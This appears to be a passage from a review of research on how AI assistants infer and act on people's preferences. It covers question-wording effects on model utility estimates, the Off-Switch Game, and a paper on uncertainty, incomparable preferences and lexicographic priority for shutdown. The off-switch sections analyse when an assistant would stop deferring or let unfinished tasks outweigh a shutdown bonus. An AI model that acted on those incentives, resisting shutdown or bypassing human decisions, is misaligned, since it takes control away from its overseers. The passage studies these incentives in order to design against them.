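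Answers to the two types of question differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In one to six of the 48 comparisons per model, the answers clearly favoured different offers, so a booking system's choice would depend on which type its designer used. Splitting one large change into small steps also affected the answers. In a small test with apartment sizes and flight times, GPT-OSS 120B's total differed from its direct answer by 8% of the price with two steps and by 36% with sixteen.

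Ford and colleagues recommend checking a model's judgements against those of real people, and repeating their test before using a model in a new setting. They collected no human answers, so they can't tell which type of question represents people better, or whether people would be more consistent than a model. There may also be no correct figure to recover. One description is of a traveller willing to "pay somewhat more for a shorter flight". Someone who wrote that might have no exact amount in mind, and a model that has to supply one may give different amounts in response to different questions.

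A designer could therefore keep a set of utility functions that covers the answers to both types of question. If every function favours the same flight, the system can book it. Otherwise, the system can ask the traveller about the trade-off on which the functions differ. This would avoid treating an effect of the question's wording as the traveller's preference, though it would not make the model's figures accurate.

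### Uncertainty, incomparability and absolute priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, argues that a safe assistant must be uncertain about what the person wants, allow for options that the person can't compare, and give some instructions absolute priority.

The argument builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a simple model of a robot that can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. In the newer version, the person first sends the assistant a record of past choices. The assistant uses this record to work out how likely various utility functions are to be the person's. It can then carry out a new plan, keep things as they are, or defer, letting the person decide. Its only goal is to maximise the person's utility.

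Suppose an assistant is considering a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting is then also worth 0 on average. Deferring to someone who always chooses correctly is worth 5, and deferring to someone who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time is worth 4. If the assistant were certain that the plan was worth 10, deferring to that second person would be worth only 9, so it would act without asking. More generally, Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant with no uncertainty never gains by deferring to a person who sometimes errs. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Even an uncertain assistant would stop asking in the example if interrupting the person reduced the value of deferring by more than 4.

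**Incomparability.** Now suppose the person has two utility functions, such as income and enjoyment, and someone forces her to choose between options on which they conflict. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she weighs them slightly differently each time. Her chance of choosing x over y is then approximately

P(x over y) = Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|))

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's leads on the two functions, t is her average weight on the first, τ is roughly how much that weight varies, and Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the Thurstone model. With Mara's figures, an average weight of 0.5 and a τ of 0.1, she chooses law over music 50% of the time. She nearly always chooses law with the small raise over law without it, but chooses law with the raise over music only 59% of the time. This is the pattern that the sweetening test looks for.

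An assistant that assumes a person has one utility function may mistake this variation for error. If it is also certain of its estimate of that function, it will see no reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore criticise the common practice of training models on people's forced choices between two answers, and propose letting people say that they can't compare the two.

With that change, if the person makes no errors, no other option is better than deferring to her on every utility function. But acting without asking may also pass this test, so the assistant needs a further rule that requires it to defer in such cases. The model also assumes that a person who can't compare the plan with the current situation will keep things as they are, so her decision may depend on which option is already in place.

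**Absolute priority.** The last requirement concerns shutdown. The assistant could receive a bonus for obeying the current instruction, whether that is to shut down or to keep running. But if the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, eleven unfinished tasks outweigh it. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but every obedient option would then have infinite utility, and the assistant could not tell good ones from bad ones. The proposed solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the assistant compares options by obedience first and considers the tasks only if obedience is tied. Thornley's proposal instead removes the preference about when shutdown comes.

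Giving one rule absolute priority causes problems when consequences are uncertain. If "do not kill" came first, an assistant asked to drive out for coffee might have to refuse, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues use this example, and reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer and that people can prepare for its effects, as a pilot can take over from an autopilot. Their reply is reasonable when obeying is a yes-or-no matter. But if the assistant compared actions by its chances of receiving future instructions, it would have to sacrifice any amount of useful work to improve those chances slightly.

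"Requires" is also too strong for this part of the argument. If the total value of the tasks is limited, a large enough finite bonus produces the same obedience.

### Ask, defer, act on agreement or pick

Asking is the best policy when the person knows what she prefers and can answer easily. If her preference is unsettled, the assistant's wording may influence her answer. The assistant can reduce this influence by wording the question in two ways, accepting "I can't say" as an answer, and asking about matters she has settled, such as the lowest salary she would take. It can't do any of this if she is unreachable before the deadline.

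The assistant could instead defer, leaving Mara to write the reply herself. This suits a choice of career, since any preference the decision creates will then come from her own act. It works less well if she understands the options much less than the assistant does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving the human more information can make an assistant less ready to defer. If Mara puts off replying, the offer lapses, which has the same result as declining it.

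A more cautious assistant would do only what is best on every sharpening. If asking for the raise carries no risk, the assistant can ask without consulting Mara, because she prefers a higher salary at every weight. But this policy doesn't determine whether to accept the job. It also depends on having the right range of weights. If the range is too narrow, the assistant will treat some unsettled preferences as settled, and if it is too wide, almost no action will be best at every weight.

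For small, reversible choices, the assistant can pick an option and tell the person that it did. A travel assistant might book the better-rated hotel, explain that the request left open how much quality was worth, and say how long cancellation is free. Telling them is useful only while they can still change the choice, so this is a poor way to accept a job for someone. The pick may also be less arbitrary than it seems, because Betley and colleagues found that models asked to choose at random can favour what they prefer. Using ordinary software to make the random choice would avoid this.

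Separate choices can also add up to a loss, as when the two swaps in the money pump cost Mara her raise, so the assistant needs a record of the options it has turned down for her. It should mark these decisions as its own so that it doesn't later mistake them for evidence of what she wants.
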